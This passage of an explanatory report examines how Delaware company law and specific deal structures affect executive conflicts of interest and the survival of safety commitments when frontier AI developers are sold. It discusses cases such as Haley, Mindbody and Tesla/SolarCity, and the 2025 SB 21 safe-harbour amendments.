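# Governance safeguards when frontier AI developers are acquired or merged

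## How an AI developer is sold and what its safety commitments are

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known developers have all made safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test, secure, restrict or pause their models. Two problems can arise when a developer is sold. The executives who negotiate the deal may gain from it personally in ways the other owners do not, and so may accept a worse price or a worse buyer. The buyer may also be free to drop the developer's safety commitments.

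Company law has old and detailed rules to protect shareholders when a negotiator has a conflict of interest. Safety commitments mostly benefit people who own no shares, so these rules do little to stop a buyer from dropping those commitments. Whether anything else stops the buyer depends on the form of the deal and how legally binding the commitments are. Delaware law matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated there.

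### The four forms of deal

The simplest way to buy a company is to buy its shares from the stockholders. The company remains the same legal entity under a new owner. Each stockholder decides individually whether to sell, and Delaware's statute does not require a collective vote. When a company has many stockholders, some may refuse, so buyers of widely held companies often acquire the remaining shares through a merger. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, a buyer whose offer has brought in enough shares to win a stockholder vote on the merger can complete it without holding that vote.

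In a triangular merger, the buyer sets up a new subsidiary to merge with the target. In the usual version, a reverse triangular merger, the subsidiary merges into the target and disappears, and the target survives, wholly owned by the buyer. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was a triangular merger that kept xAI as a subsidiary. A lawyer explains in Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* that this structure is attractive partly because the target's earlier liabilities do not necessarily become the parent's. The target's board must approve the merger agreement and declare it advisable, and then the holders of a majority of the target's outstanding voting stock must adopt it. That vote binds the minority, who in many cases can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to set a fair value for their shares. The buyer's stockholders get no vote under these merger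 rules, because the buyer is not one of the merging companies.

A buyer can also purchase a developer's assets, such as its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), code, data and computers. The selling company continues to exist and holds the cash from the sale. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter requires approval by the board and a majority of the outstanding stock when a company sells "all or substantially all" of its assets. The board can usually approve smaller sales alone. The statute does not define "substantially all". According to a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), judges ask whether the assets are vital to the company's operation and whether the sale is out of the ordinary and affects the company's existence and purpose. A developer that sold its only frontier model would struggle to argue that it had kept the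 substance of its business. A charter can require additional votes. The charter of Stream, a company in a Delaware Supreme Court case, required a separate majority of one class of stockholders for any disposal of substantially all its assets or intellectual property.

The newest form is the licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires a developer's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how the large company approaches a start-up with unusually good engineers, hires the best of them, and pays for a licence to the intellectual property, often a non-exclusive one. The large company usually buys no shares, or only a minority. Because control of the start-up does not formally change, the deal avoids the notification and waiting period that US antitrust law imposes on large acquisitions, so the parties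 can close it quickly. The Federal Trade Commission indicated in early 2026 that it would look harder at such deals (*Current Developments in Takeover Law and Practice*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). The start-up keeps its name and legal form, but the Federation of American Scientists describes it as often hollowed out.

It is less clear who must approve a licence-and-hire deal. The board has general authority over the company's business, which includes granting licences, and each employee decides whether to take the new job. The rule on selling substantially all assets covers a "sale, lease or exchange", and a developer that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology, so a board can reasonably argue that stockholders need not vote. That argument weakens as the licence gets broader and more of the staff leave. In practice the parties often pay to avoid legal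 disputes. Hutchinson argues that the licence fee serves to buy off claims that investors might otherwise bring against the board and founders. By her account, Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection AI included about $620 million for the licence and another $30 million for a waiver of legal rights over the mass hiring.

### What executives owe, and what they stand to gain

A fiduciary must act for another person's benefit within the scope of their relationship. Morrison Foerster's *Ask a MoFo* confirms that a corporation's directors and officers are fiduciaries. Stockholders elect the directors, who sit on the board, while the officers are the chief executive and other senior managers. Under Delaware law, both groups owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company and its stockholders ahead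 of themselves. The Faegre Drinker guide for directors adds that they must disclose material conflicts when the law requires it. If most of the board has no conflict and acts carefully and in good faith, judges will not second-guess its decision. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls this presumption the centrepiece of the state's corporation law. Courts examine the decision more closely when those conditions are not met.

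The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, in which the person with the conflict withdraws from negotiating, discussing and voting on the matter. All three are necessary because a chief executive who negotiates the price can shape the deal even if they abstain from the board's vote.

Sometimes the person with the conflict is a controlling stockholder, an owner with enough votes or influence to decide what the company does. Under Section 144 of the Delaware Code, a person controls a company if they hold a majority of the votes, have the right to choose a majority of the board, or hold at least a third of the votes and have managerial authority that, combined with those votes, gives them majority power in practice. Founders of AI companies can meet the third test.

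Executives can have several kinds of personal interest in a sale:

- Shares that vest early. Executives usually earn their stock over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave. Some agreements release the rest as soon as a sale closes, which can make a sale this year worth far more to the executive than another four years of independence.
- A job or pay package from the buyer. The law firm Katten tells buyers of AI companies to examine retention packages and equity incentives, because the buyer may want the researchers as much as the product. An executive who is discussing a salary with the buyer while bargaining over the price has a reason to keep the buyer happy.
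- Stakes in both companies. Someone who owns a larger share of the buyer than of the target gains from a low price.
- A wish for cash. Private shares are hard to sell, and a founder or investment fund that needs money soon may prefer a quick cash deal to a better one later.

Owning shares in the target is not, alone, on this list. Section 144 counts a director's benefit as a "material interest" only if stockholders generally do not share it and it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's judgment. Avoiding a loss also counts as a benefit, so a promise not to sue a departing founder could qualify.

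The size of these interests depends on the form of the deal. In a merger or share purchase, every holder of the same stock ordinarily gets the same price, and the executive's extra gain is added to that. Hutchinson writes that in a licence-and-hire deal, the gains often go mainly to the founders and engineers the large company hires, while investors and remaining employees generally receive far less than they would from a full acquisition. The founders and engineers who gain are also in the best position to negotiate the deal.

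None of this bears directly on safety. A board could exclude every conflicted executive, run a fair auction and get an excellent price from a buyer that plans to shut down the safety team, and the stockholders would have little to complain about. Public benefit corporations are a partial exception, because their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' returns. What happens to the safety team's work after a sale therefore depends on the developer's safety commitments.

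### Five kinds of safety commitment

The most detailed commitments are in published safety frameworks, where developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as a model being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model, and sometimes before training it further. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

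Developers have also made promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered safety testing before release. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more had joined, for a total of twenty, by the time METR counted twelve frameworks. These promises carry political weight but include no penalty for breaking them.

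Safety commitments in contracts with customers and suppliers are binding. A customer might require a certain level of security testing, and a cloud provider might forbid certain uses of its computers. If the developer breaks such a term, the other party can sue. The other party can also waive the term, and outsiders who benefit from it usually have no say.

A charter provision is a rule in the company's founding document, such as a stated public purpose or an independent trust's right to choose some of the directors. It binds the board as long as it remains in the charter.

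Finally, some duties come from statute. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

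The table shows what generally happens to each kind of commitment in each form of deal. "Triangular merger" here means the usual reverse kind. A specific contract or charter can change any entry.

| Commitment | Purchase of shares | Triangular merger | Purchase of assets | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Passes with the company; the new owner can revise it | Passes with the subsidiary; the parent can have it revised | Lapses for the models sold, unless the buyer adopts it | Stays with the emptied company |
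| Promise to a government | Passes with the company, with no penalty for dropping it | Stays the subsidiary's promise; the parent has promised nothing | Lapses in practice, unless the buyer makes its own | Stays with the emptied company |
| Contract with a customer or supplier | Passes with the company, unless a change of control lets the other party end it | Passes with the subsidiary, with the same exception; does not bind the parent | Passes only if the buyer takes the contract over, often with the other party's consent | Stays with the emptied company |
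| Charter provision | Passes with the company until the new owner amends it | Lapses if the merger agreement rewrites the charter | Stays with the emptied seller | Stays with the emptied company |
| Statutory duty | Continues while the company meets the statute's definition | Continues for the subsidiary on the same condition | Binds the buyer only if the buyer meets the definition | Binds the buyer only if the buyer meets the definition |

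The asset-purchase column is based on a general rule of American law that an asset buyer takes on only the liabilities it agrees to take. The rule has exceptions, for instance when the purchase is effectively a merger.

Even contracts, which seem to be the strongest of these commitments in a merger, may give the other party little protection. *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions* (Gallardo, 2013) describes a dispute over Roche's purchase of BioVeris. BioVeris had signed an agreement that neither party could assign "by operation of law or otherwise" without the other's consent. The other party argued that the merger was such an assignment, and alleged that within months Roche had laid off all 200 BioVeris employees and closed its Maryland facility. The court ruled for Roche because BioVeris had survived the merger and still owned everything it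 had owned before, so it had assigned nothing. A customer of an acquired AI developer could likewise be left with a valid contract and nobody at the subsidiary to perform it.

Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) reports that many contracts for computing power treat any change of control as an assignment that needs the provider's consent. A provider with sole discretion over consent can ask for something in return, and in principle it could ask the buyer to keep a safety policy. However, the consequences Mayer Brown lists for a missing consent are commercial, such as termination, higher prices and lost capacity.

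A covenant, or binding promise, in the contract between buyer and seller could also protect safety commitments. Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* reports that AI deals increasingly use covenants tied to performance, such as model quality, uptime and safety. Katten points out that a target may alter its safety guardrails between signing and closing, and advises the parties to explicitly address changes that could affect value, regulatory status or integration. Such a restriction protects what the buyer is paying for, and it ends at closing, after which the buyer can change the guardrails itself.

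Charter provisions are legally binding, but a merger can easily remove them. Delaware's merger statute lets the merger agreement replace the surviving company's entire charter, and the change takes effect automatically with the merger. The same vote that approves the sale can therefore delete a safety provision, unless the charter gives someone else a veto.

Developers' safety frameworks hold most of the detail about what they will do. Most of these frameworks began as voluntary documents, and whoever controls the company can revise them. All twelve that METR examined include provisions for updates. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The study also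 found that most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and that some commitments had been weakened in revision without a clear justification. A new owner could often avoid a commitment without breaking the framework, either by interpreting loose wording generously or by publishing a new version. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but developers still write the text, and after a sale the buyer controls the developer.

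## Court rulings on executives who negotiate a sale with a personal interest

A new owner can usually rewrite a developer's safety framework, so the choice of buyer matters for safety, and the chief executive often has the most influence over that choice. Delaware judges have dealt with self-interested chief executives for decades. Their leading cases involve companies in cosmetics, consulting, solar panels, gas pipelines and booking software for yoga studios. None involves an AI developer, but the same duties apply to the managers of any Delaware corporation.

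### Three levels of scrutiny

When stockholders challenge a sale, the judge first chooses a standard of review, which determines how closely the court will examine the deal and which side must prove its case. The parties therefore fight hard over the standard. These cases start in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Its head, McCormick (2023), compared the arguments in *In Re Mindbody, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* to a choose-your-own-adventure story in which all the plaintiffs' paths led to liability and all the defendant's paths led to exoneration.

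The default and most lenient standard is the business judgment rule, a presumption that protects careful directors who have no conflict. Stockholders who sue must rebut it, for example by showing that the directors were badly informed or acted in bad faith. The rule covers even some very large mergers. When the owners of one widely held public company exchange their shares for shares in another, Delaware courts see no change of control, because a large, changing group of investors owns the company both before and after.

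Enhanced scrutiny comes from *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), a Delaware Supreme Court case about a takeover fight for the cosmetics company Revlon. The court held that once a company is for sale, or its break-up has become inevitable, the directors must seek the highest price for the stockholders. In what *Revlon in Review* (Terrell, 2024) describes as perhaps the decision's most quoted passage, directors change from "defenders of the corporate bastion" into auctioneers. Today, the standard trigger for this duty is a cash merger.

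Under enhanced scrutiny, the burden of proof moves to the directors and officers. They must show that they decided in a reasonable way, on adequate information, and that their actions were reasonable in the circumstances. They do not have to prove that they got the best possible price. Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022) describes the duty as taking reasonable steps towards the best available price.

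Under a 2015 ruling, *Corwin*, directors can avoid enhanced scrutiny if a majority of the disinterested stockholders approve the deal freely and with all the material facts. The court then applies the business judgment rule, and stockholders who sue can no longer rebut its presumption in the directors' favor. Directors lose this protection if the company's disclosures omit even one material fact.

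Entire fairness is the strictest standard. It requires defendants to prove both a fair price and fair dealing, which covers how they timed, negotiated, disclosed and approved the deal. Its modern form comes from *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. The Signal Companies owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two UOP directors used UOP's own data to study the price range in which a buyout would benefit Signal. They gave the study to Signal but not to their fellow directors or the minority stockholders.

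Courts usually apply the entire fairness standard when a controlling stockholder has interests on both sides of a deal. They may also apply it when an officer deceives the board during a sale, under a theory called fraud on the board, though McCormick described that theory as still developing. Licht argues in *Farewell to Fairness* for abandoning the standard, and a 2025 Delaware statute has made it easier to avoid.

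### Hiding a pay proposal from the board

*City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, a 2020 Delaware Supreme Court ruling, concerns a chief executive who did not disclose his future pay. John Haley ran the consulting firm Towers Watson and led its merger negotiations with the insurance broker Willis. Pillsbury values the merger at $18 billion.

The companies signed the merger agreement in June 2015. Towers was performing better and had the higher market value, but its stockholders would get only 49.9% of the combined company, plus a special dividend of $4.87 a share. The package was worth 9% less than their shares were before the merger was announced. The Towers board knew that Haley would run the combined company, since one of its directors had proposed him for the job.

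In September 2015, Towers stockholders had yet to vote on the deal, and many disliked it. That month ValueAct, an investment fund that owned about 10% of Willis, presented Haley with a three-page pay proposal. Under it, he could earn more than $140 million in his first three years at the new company. His long-term share awards at Towers could have earned him about $24 million at most over his last three years there. Haley did not tell the board about the proposal, and according to the stockholders who later sued, the board did not know how much he might earn at the new company.

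By November it looked as though the Towers stockholders might reject the merger. Haley and ValueAct's co-founder, Jeffrey Ubben, agreed to raise the dividend to $10. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, said it should be at least $13.44. The original dividend would have totalled $337 million, which implies about 69 million shares, so the $3.44 difference was worth roughly $240 million to the Towers stockholders. They approved the new terms with 62% in favour. The plaintiffs argued that Haley had asked for the minimum that would win the vote because he wanted the deal to close.

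The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, reasoning that the board already expected Haley to get a raise and that the proposal was not binding. Four of the five judges on appeal disagreed. Because the merger was a share swap between widely held companies, the business judgment rule applied at the outset. To rebut it on the basis of one director's conflict, stockholders must show that he had a material personal interest in the deal, that he did not disclose it to the board, and that a reasonable director would have considered that interest significant.

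The majority held that the stockholders had adequately alleged all of this. The proposal had deepened a conflict that the board thought it understood. The proposal's non-binding status did not matter because Haley allegedly believed he could get the money, and Ubben was likely to join the new company's board and perhaps its pay committee. The chair of Towers' own pay committee had testified in a related case that he would have wanted to know about such discussions.

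Justice Vaughn dissented. He accepted the legal test but thought the board would have learned nothing important from the proposal, because it already knew that a large raise awaited Haley when it let him negotiate. The majority did not find that Haley had put himself first. It took the allegations as true and decided only that the claim could go ahead. The ruling is therefore good evidence of what an executive must disclose, but it does little to establish what Haley did.

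The Delaware Supreme Court also said that a board does nothing inherently wrong by letting a conflicted chief executive negotiate, as long as it knows about the conflict and manages it properly, so recusal is not automatically required. Pillsbury's advice to its clients is more cautious. It says officers should generally not negotiate their own pay without involving the board, and directors should ask their negotiators about conflicts instead of waiting for them to volunteer the information.

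### Steering a sale towards a favoured buyer

The facts of the Mindbody case are much better established because it went to a full trial. Potter Anderson's *In re Mindbody, Inc., S'holder Litig* notes that neither side challenged the trial court's factual findings on appeal.

Richard Stollmeyer founded Mindbody, which sold software to gyms, spas and yoga studios. By 2018 he was exhausted, and about 98% of his wealth was in Mindbody's shares. He could sell only a little at a time, which he later compared to "sucking through a very small straw". In September he told Vista, a private equity firm, that he wanted to find a "good home" for the company. The board had not authorised him to explore a sale. In October he attended a Vista event for chief executives of companies it had bought, and watched presentations about how rich some of them had become. He told a colleague that Vista's people "really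 love me, I love them".

Vista sent an expression of interest on October 15. Stollmeyer waited until October 23 to tell most of his directors. A banker then told Vista that Stollmeyer wanted at least $40 a share, and on November 10 Stollmeyer called Vista to say that a formal sale process was coming. The call broke rules that a board committee had set for contact with bidders.

Vista used the time to commission market research, while the other financial bidders heard about the sale only in early December. When Vista made its final offer of $36.50 a share on December 20, its one remaining rival needed two more weeks.

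McCormick found Stollmeyer liable under enhanced scrutiny, even though the offer was 68% above the market price and several directors thought it was a good one. The board could not run a reasonable process because it did not know what he was doing. Stollmeyer argued that his large shareholding gave him the same interest in a high price as the other shareholders. She rejected this because he also wanted quick cash, and he expected to keep his job and receive new shares under Vista. That expectation was enough to create a conflict, even though he had no employment agreement with Vista at the time and began to negotiate one only after the merger closed.

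The stockholders asked for damages based on a price of $40, the most that Vista's investment committee had authorised. Vista's most senior deal-maker had predicted that bidding would end at $37.50, so McCormick set the damages at $1 a share plus interest. She also found that Stollmeyer had given stockholders a sanitised account of his dealings with Vista before they voted, so their vote could not protect him. Czachorowski, a Delaware attorney, reports that in December 2024 the state's Supreme Court upheld both findings against him.

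An older case shows that a tip can matter even if the other bidder could still have won. In the 1980s the chief executive of Macmillan, a publisher, told the investment firm KKR what its rival, Maxwell, had bid. The trial judge found that the tip had neither misled Maxwell nor stopped it from making a winning offer, and so declined to block a lockup agreement that favoured KKR. In 1989 the Delaware Supreme Court held that this conclusion conflicted with the judge's own findings about the unfairness of the bidding.

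### A fair price after a flawed process

Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar panel company, shows that an executive with a personal interest in a deal can win in court even under the strictest standard of review. Tesla paid $2.6 billion in shares in 2016. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, sat on both boards and owned about 22% of each company, according to McGuireWoods' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Tesla’s 2016 Acquisition of SolarCity* (2023).

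Musk held equal stakes in Tesla and SolarCity, so if Tesla overpaid, he would have gained as a SolarCity stockholder roughly what he lost as a Tesla stockholder. Tesla's other stockholders had no such protection unless they also held SolarCity shares. Some of them sued for $13 billion, arguing that SolarCity was insolvent and that Musk had dominated the Tesla board that agreed to buy it.

It was unclear whether Musk, who held 22% of Tesla, controlled the company. The trial judge, Joseph Slights, assumed without deciding that he did, and applied the entire fairness standard. Slights criticised Tesla for not having a special committee, meaning a group of independent directors with the power to refuse the deal, and Musk for being more involved than someone with his conflict should have been. But Slights found in 2022 that the price was fair, and Musk owed nothing.

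The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld a ruling for Elon Musk in *In Re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2023). Baker Botts' *Entire Fairness* reports that the judges were somewhat dissatisfied with the lower court's decision but treated the fairness of the price as paramount. As Weinstein, Richter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee*, a controlling stockholder can therefore win without a special committee, the most common procedural safeguard. Going without one is risky, though, since Musk spent years in litigation and had to prove his case at trial.

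A fair price may be harder to establish for a frontier developer, because its value depends on guesses about future technology. This uncertainty could hurt the defendants, who have the burden of proof, or help them, because a judge can find many prices fair when reasonable valuations differ by tens of billions of dollars. It matters for founders with stakes in several companies, as Musk had again when SpaceX bought xAI.

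### When the buyer is liable

A buyer owes no fiduciary duty to the target's stockholders, but they can sue it for aiding and abetting an executive's breach. They must show that the buyer knowingly participated in the breach and that the breach caused damage.

McCormick had held Vista liable on this basis. The merger agreement required Vista to tell Mindbody if the documents for stockholders left out anything important. Vista's staff reviewed the documents, knew about the missing meetings and calls, and did not tell Mindbody. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court reversed this part of her judgment. Linklaters (2025) reports that the judges found no "knowing participation" by Vista.

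The court went further in June 2025, in a case about Columbia Pipeline Group. TransCanada, now called TC Energy, had bought Columbia in 2016 for about $10 billion. Bookout, Larkin and Micheletti (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms Protection of Arm’s-Length Bargaining*, note that the deal led to significant change-in-control payments, which fall due when a company gets a new owner. According to Sidley's *With a Fresh Look at the Facts in Columbia Pipeline*, the claims were that Columbia's officers were looking for an exit and cared more about getting a deal done than about their duties to the stockholders.

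The Court of Chancery found in 2023 that TransCanada had aided and abetted the officers, but the Supreme Court reversed that judgment. According to Pillsbury, a buyer is now liable only if it actually knew both that the executive had committed a breach and that its own conduct was wrongful; it is not enough that the buyer should have known. The buyer must also have given the executive substantial and active help. The reversal freed TransCanada from paying an award that Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Unprecedented Aiding and Abetting Decision Against Third-Party Acquiror* (2025) puts at approximately $200 million and a blog post, *Aiding & Abetting* (2025), puts at $400 million.

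A good argument for this rule is that buyers are supposed to bargain hard and usually can't see what a chief executive has told the board. If they were liable for every conflict they might have noticed, they would bid less often or offer less. But the rule often leaves stockholders with a claim against an individual, who may be unable to pay for the losses on a very large deal.

A buyer that secretly offers an executive money is probably in a weaker legal position than TransCanada because it knows about the offer, but stockholders would still have to prove that it knew the executive was hiding the offer from the board. The Haley ruling does not settle this, because the judges sent the claims against ValueAct and Ubben back to the lower court without deciding them.

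### An invented example with two bids

Suppose a chief executive owns 2% of an AI lab, and two companies offer to buy it for cash. Bidder A offers $20 billion and promises the chief executive a personal grant of $150 million. Bidder B offers $22 billion and no grant.

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 billion | $22 billion |
| Chief executive's 2% | $400 million | $440 million |
| Personal grant | $150 million | None |
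| Chief executive's total | $550 million | $440 million |
| Other holders' 98% | $19.6 billion | $21.56 billion |

The chief executive is $110 million better off if A wins, and the other holders are $1.96 billion worse off. His shares do give him a reason to prefer B, but a weak one. His part of the $2 billion price gap is only $40 million, so any grant above $40 million outweighs it. In general, a grant outweighs an executive's shares when

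*grant > ownership stake × difference in price*

If he owned 10% of the lab, the threshold would be $200 million, and the same grant would leave him favouring B.

The executive should tell the board about the grant as soon as A raises it, including the amount and any conditions. He should do so even if the offer is informal, since the proposal in Haley's case was also non-binding. He should also disclose his contacts with A and any wish to work there. If the lab asks its stockholders to approve the sale, it must give them the same material facts before they vote.

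The rulings do not specify when the executive must step back. A board that knows about the grant can let him continue under supervision. It is safer for him to hand over the price talks with both bidders as soon as he hears of the grant, because anything he tells either bidder could give one of them an advantage. He should also leave the room when the directors compare the bids, and abstain from the vote. If the board limits his contact with bidders, he must comply.

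Now suppose the board lets him negotiate alone and he comes back with bid A. Because both offers are in cash, a court would start with enhanced scrutiny. The directors would have to explain why they let him negotiate alone and why they accepted $2 billion less. They might have a good answer, such as strong evidence that competition authorities would block bid B. Knowing about the grant would not be enough if they did nothing to manage the conflict it created.

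If he had hidden the grant, the case would look much like Mindbody, and he would probably lose. Damages could approach $1.96 billion if the stockholders proved that B would have completed the purchase at $22 billion. The misled directors would probably pay nothing, since many company charters protect directors from damages for carelessness. Mindbody's charter protected directors in this way but not officers acting as officers, so a chief executive whose company has a similar charter could be liable for carelessness as well as disloyalty.

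The business judgment rule could apply if the bids were in shares instead of cash and both bidders were widely held. If he had concealed the grant, the stockholders could rebut the rule's presumption using the test from Haley, and the defendants would then have to prove entire fairness. If he had disclosed it and a majority of independent directors had knowingly left him in charge, the stockholders would have a much harder case, because they would need to show that those directors acted carelessly or in bad faith. A plausible business reason for choosing A might defeat their claim.

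With 2% of the shares, he is far from being a controlling stockholder, so the entire fairness standard would apply only if something else triggered it, such as deceiving the board. The defendants would then have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Musk won because the judge accepted the price. Proving that the price was fair would be very difficult here with a higher cash offer available, unless B was unlikely to complete the deal.

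The answer changes little if the executive has a better motive. Suppose he turned down the grant and steered the sale to A because A would keep the lab's safety team and B would disband it. The other holders would still lose $1.96 billion. In Revlon the court held that directors may consider other groups' interests only if stockholders also benefit, and may not put those groups first once an auction has begun. An ordinary corporation's board could cite safety if it affected the value or certainty of a bid, for instance if B's plans would drive away the researchers B was paying for. The board could not safely choose the lower bid just because the public would be better off. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have more room to do so.

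### Who brings these cases and what they can win

Courts can act before a sale closes. In Revlon, the judges ruled orally on November 1, 1985, one day after the parties submitted the appeal, and upheld an order blocking the deal with the directors' preferred buyer. The more recent rulings came long after the sales had closed. Vista completed its purchase of Mindbody in February 2019, and the appeal ended in December 2024. Stollmeyer, Mindbody's chief executive, had to pay stockholders an extra $1 a share, but Vista kept the company. An AI developer's new owner could replace several generations of models in those almost six years.

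The plaintiffs were investors, including a city pension fund and a union retirement trust, who complained that they had received too little or paid too much. They chose cases that seemed worth the cost of litigation, so the rulings do not show how often executives favour a buyer for personal reasons. A safety researcher could have brought these claims about price only as a shareholder, and the judges had no reason in these cases to consider what the buyer planned to do with the company's products.

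## Company law and securities rules on recusal and disclosure

Musk won the SolarCity case in 2023, after a full trial and seven years after the deal. Most companies would rather know before they sign that a court will not overturn a deal. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law offers this assurance through a safe harbour, a set of steps that protects a conflicted deal from challenge if the company follows them. The state legislature rewrote the section in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Courts still apply the older case law to deals outside the safe harbour.

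### The steps in Section 144

The steps depend on who has the conflict.

| Who has the conflict | Steps that protect the deal |
|---|---|
| A director or officer | Approval by the disinterested directors, or by a vote of the disinterested stockholders |
| A controlling stockholder, in most deals | Approval by a committee of at least two disinterested directors, or by a vote of the disinterested stockholders |
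| A controlling stockholder who takes the company private | Both the committee's approval and the stockholders' vote |

In all three situations, the defendants can instead prove that the deal was fair, but that may take a trial.

Suppose a founder controls a developer and wants it to license its models to another company he owns. If he chooses to seek approval from a board committee, the board must appoint at least two directors to it and determine that each is disinterested, meaning they have no material interest in the deal and no material relationship with anyone who does. The board must expressly give the committee the power to negotiate and reject the deal. The members must know the material facts, including what the founder stands to gain. A majority of the disinterested members must then approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, which in Delaware means something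 close to recklessness.

The founder could instead make the deal conditional on a vote of the stockholders who have no stake in the conflict. They must be told the material facts and must not be coerced. A majority of the votes cast is enough, so stockholders who do not vote do not count against the deal. If the company completes either step properly, a court cannot block the licence or award damages for breach of fiduciary duty.

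Mayer Brown's *Summary Table* (2025) explains that a listed company generally goes private when a deal ends the listing or registration of its shares. For an unlisted company, the Delaware Code's definition of going private covers deals in which a controller acquires substantially all the other holders' shares "but not those of the controlling stockholder". A founder who buys out everyone else therefore needs both the committee's approval and the shareholder vote, but one who sells the whole developer, including his own shares, to an outsider and receives a side payment seems to need only one.

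If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, a court presumes that the director is disinterested, and a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. The amended Delaware law also spares controlling stockholders from paying damages for carelessness alone (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*, 2025). They remain liable for disloyalty and bad faith.

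A court can block a deal that violates a company's charter or bylaws, even when the company has followed every step. A safety provision in the charter therefore remains binding, at least until someone with enough votes removes it.

### From two protections to one

Delaware's judges used to be much more suspicious of controlling stockholders. In the 1983 *Weinberger* ruling, they wrote that there was no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties in the state. In rulings from 1985 and 1994, they held that approval by either an independent committee or the minority stockholders would shift the burden of proof to the plaintiff. But the court would still examine whether the deal was entirely fair, so the controller usually faced expensive litigation.

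Under a 2014 ruling known as *MFW*, courts would apply the lenient business judgment rule to a controller's buyout of the minority if both a committee and a vote of the minority shareholders approved it. The committee had to be independent, choose its own advisers, be free to reject the deal, and negotiate the price with care. The minority shareholders had to vote with full information and without coercion. Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) adds that the controller had to accept both conditions before any substantive talks. Otherwise, the controller could have offered the vote during bargaining in return for a lower price.

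In 2024, the *Match* ruling extended these requirements from buyouts to other deals in which a controller gets a benefit the other stockholders do not share. A year later, SB 21 reversed that extension, keeping both requirements only for going-private deals. It also lets a company wait until it submits a deal to stockholders to make the deal conditional on their vote. *Match* had also required every committee member to be independent. Under SB 21, a court that disagrees with the board about one member's independence will still respect the committee's decision if a majority of the members it considers independent approved the deal.

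A dispute over an Idaho wind project shows the difference. Clearway Energy bought an interest in the project from its majority stockholder for $117 million, up from an initial price of $107 million. A committee approved the purchase, but the minority stockholders did not vote on it. Under *Match*, the majority stockholder would have needed that vote to obtain business judgment review, whereas under SB 21 approval by a properly run committee is enough.

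Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway stockholder, sued six weeks after the governor signed the law. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid, and that SB 21 was unconstitutional because it stripped the Court of Chancery of its power to grant remedies. He also objected that the law applied to deals made before its enactment, unless someone had sued by February 17, 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both challenges to the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* on February 27, 2026. The judges reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these claims and decides whether a company has met the conditions. In their view, the legislature had changed the substance of the law, as it did in the 1980s when it let charters protect directors from damages for carelessness.

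The ruling settled the law's constitutionality but not its merits. Critics' best argument comes from the older cases, in which judges asked for approval from both the directors and the other stockholders because either group might approve a bad deal. A controller can replace directors who refuse him, and the other stockholders may fear what he will do if they vote no. Groups of legal academics filed briefs on both sides of the constitutional question.

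Supporters of SB 21 say the old rules made even fair deals costly to defend, because a controller who had used only one protection could rarely get a lawsuit dismissed early. Morris Nichols' *2025 Proposed DGCL Amendments* (2025) calls the changes a practical path that still holds managers accountable to stockholders. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) describes the law as widely seen as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of leaving. Potter Anderson, which represented the state in the case, says officials stressed the need to protect the revenue Delaware earns from incorporations. These are reasons to want fewer lawsuits, but they do not show that a committee alone gets minority stockholders as good a price as a committee and a vote together.

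### Nevada and Texas

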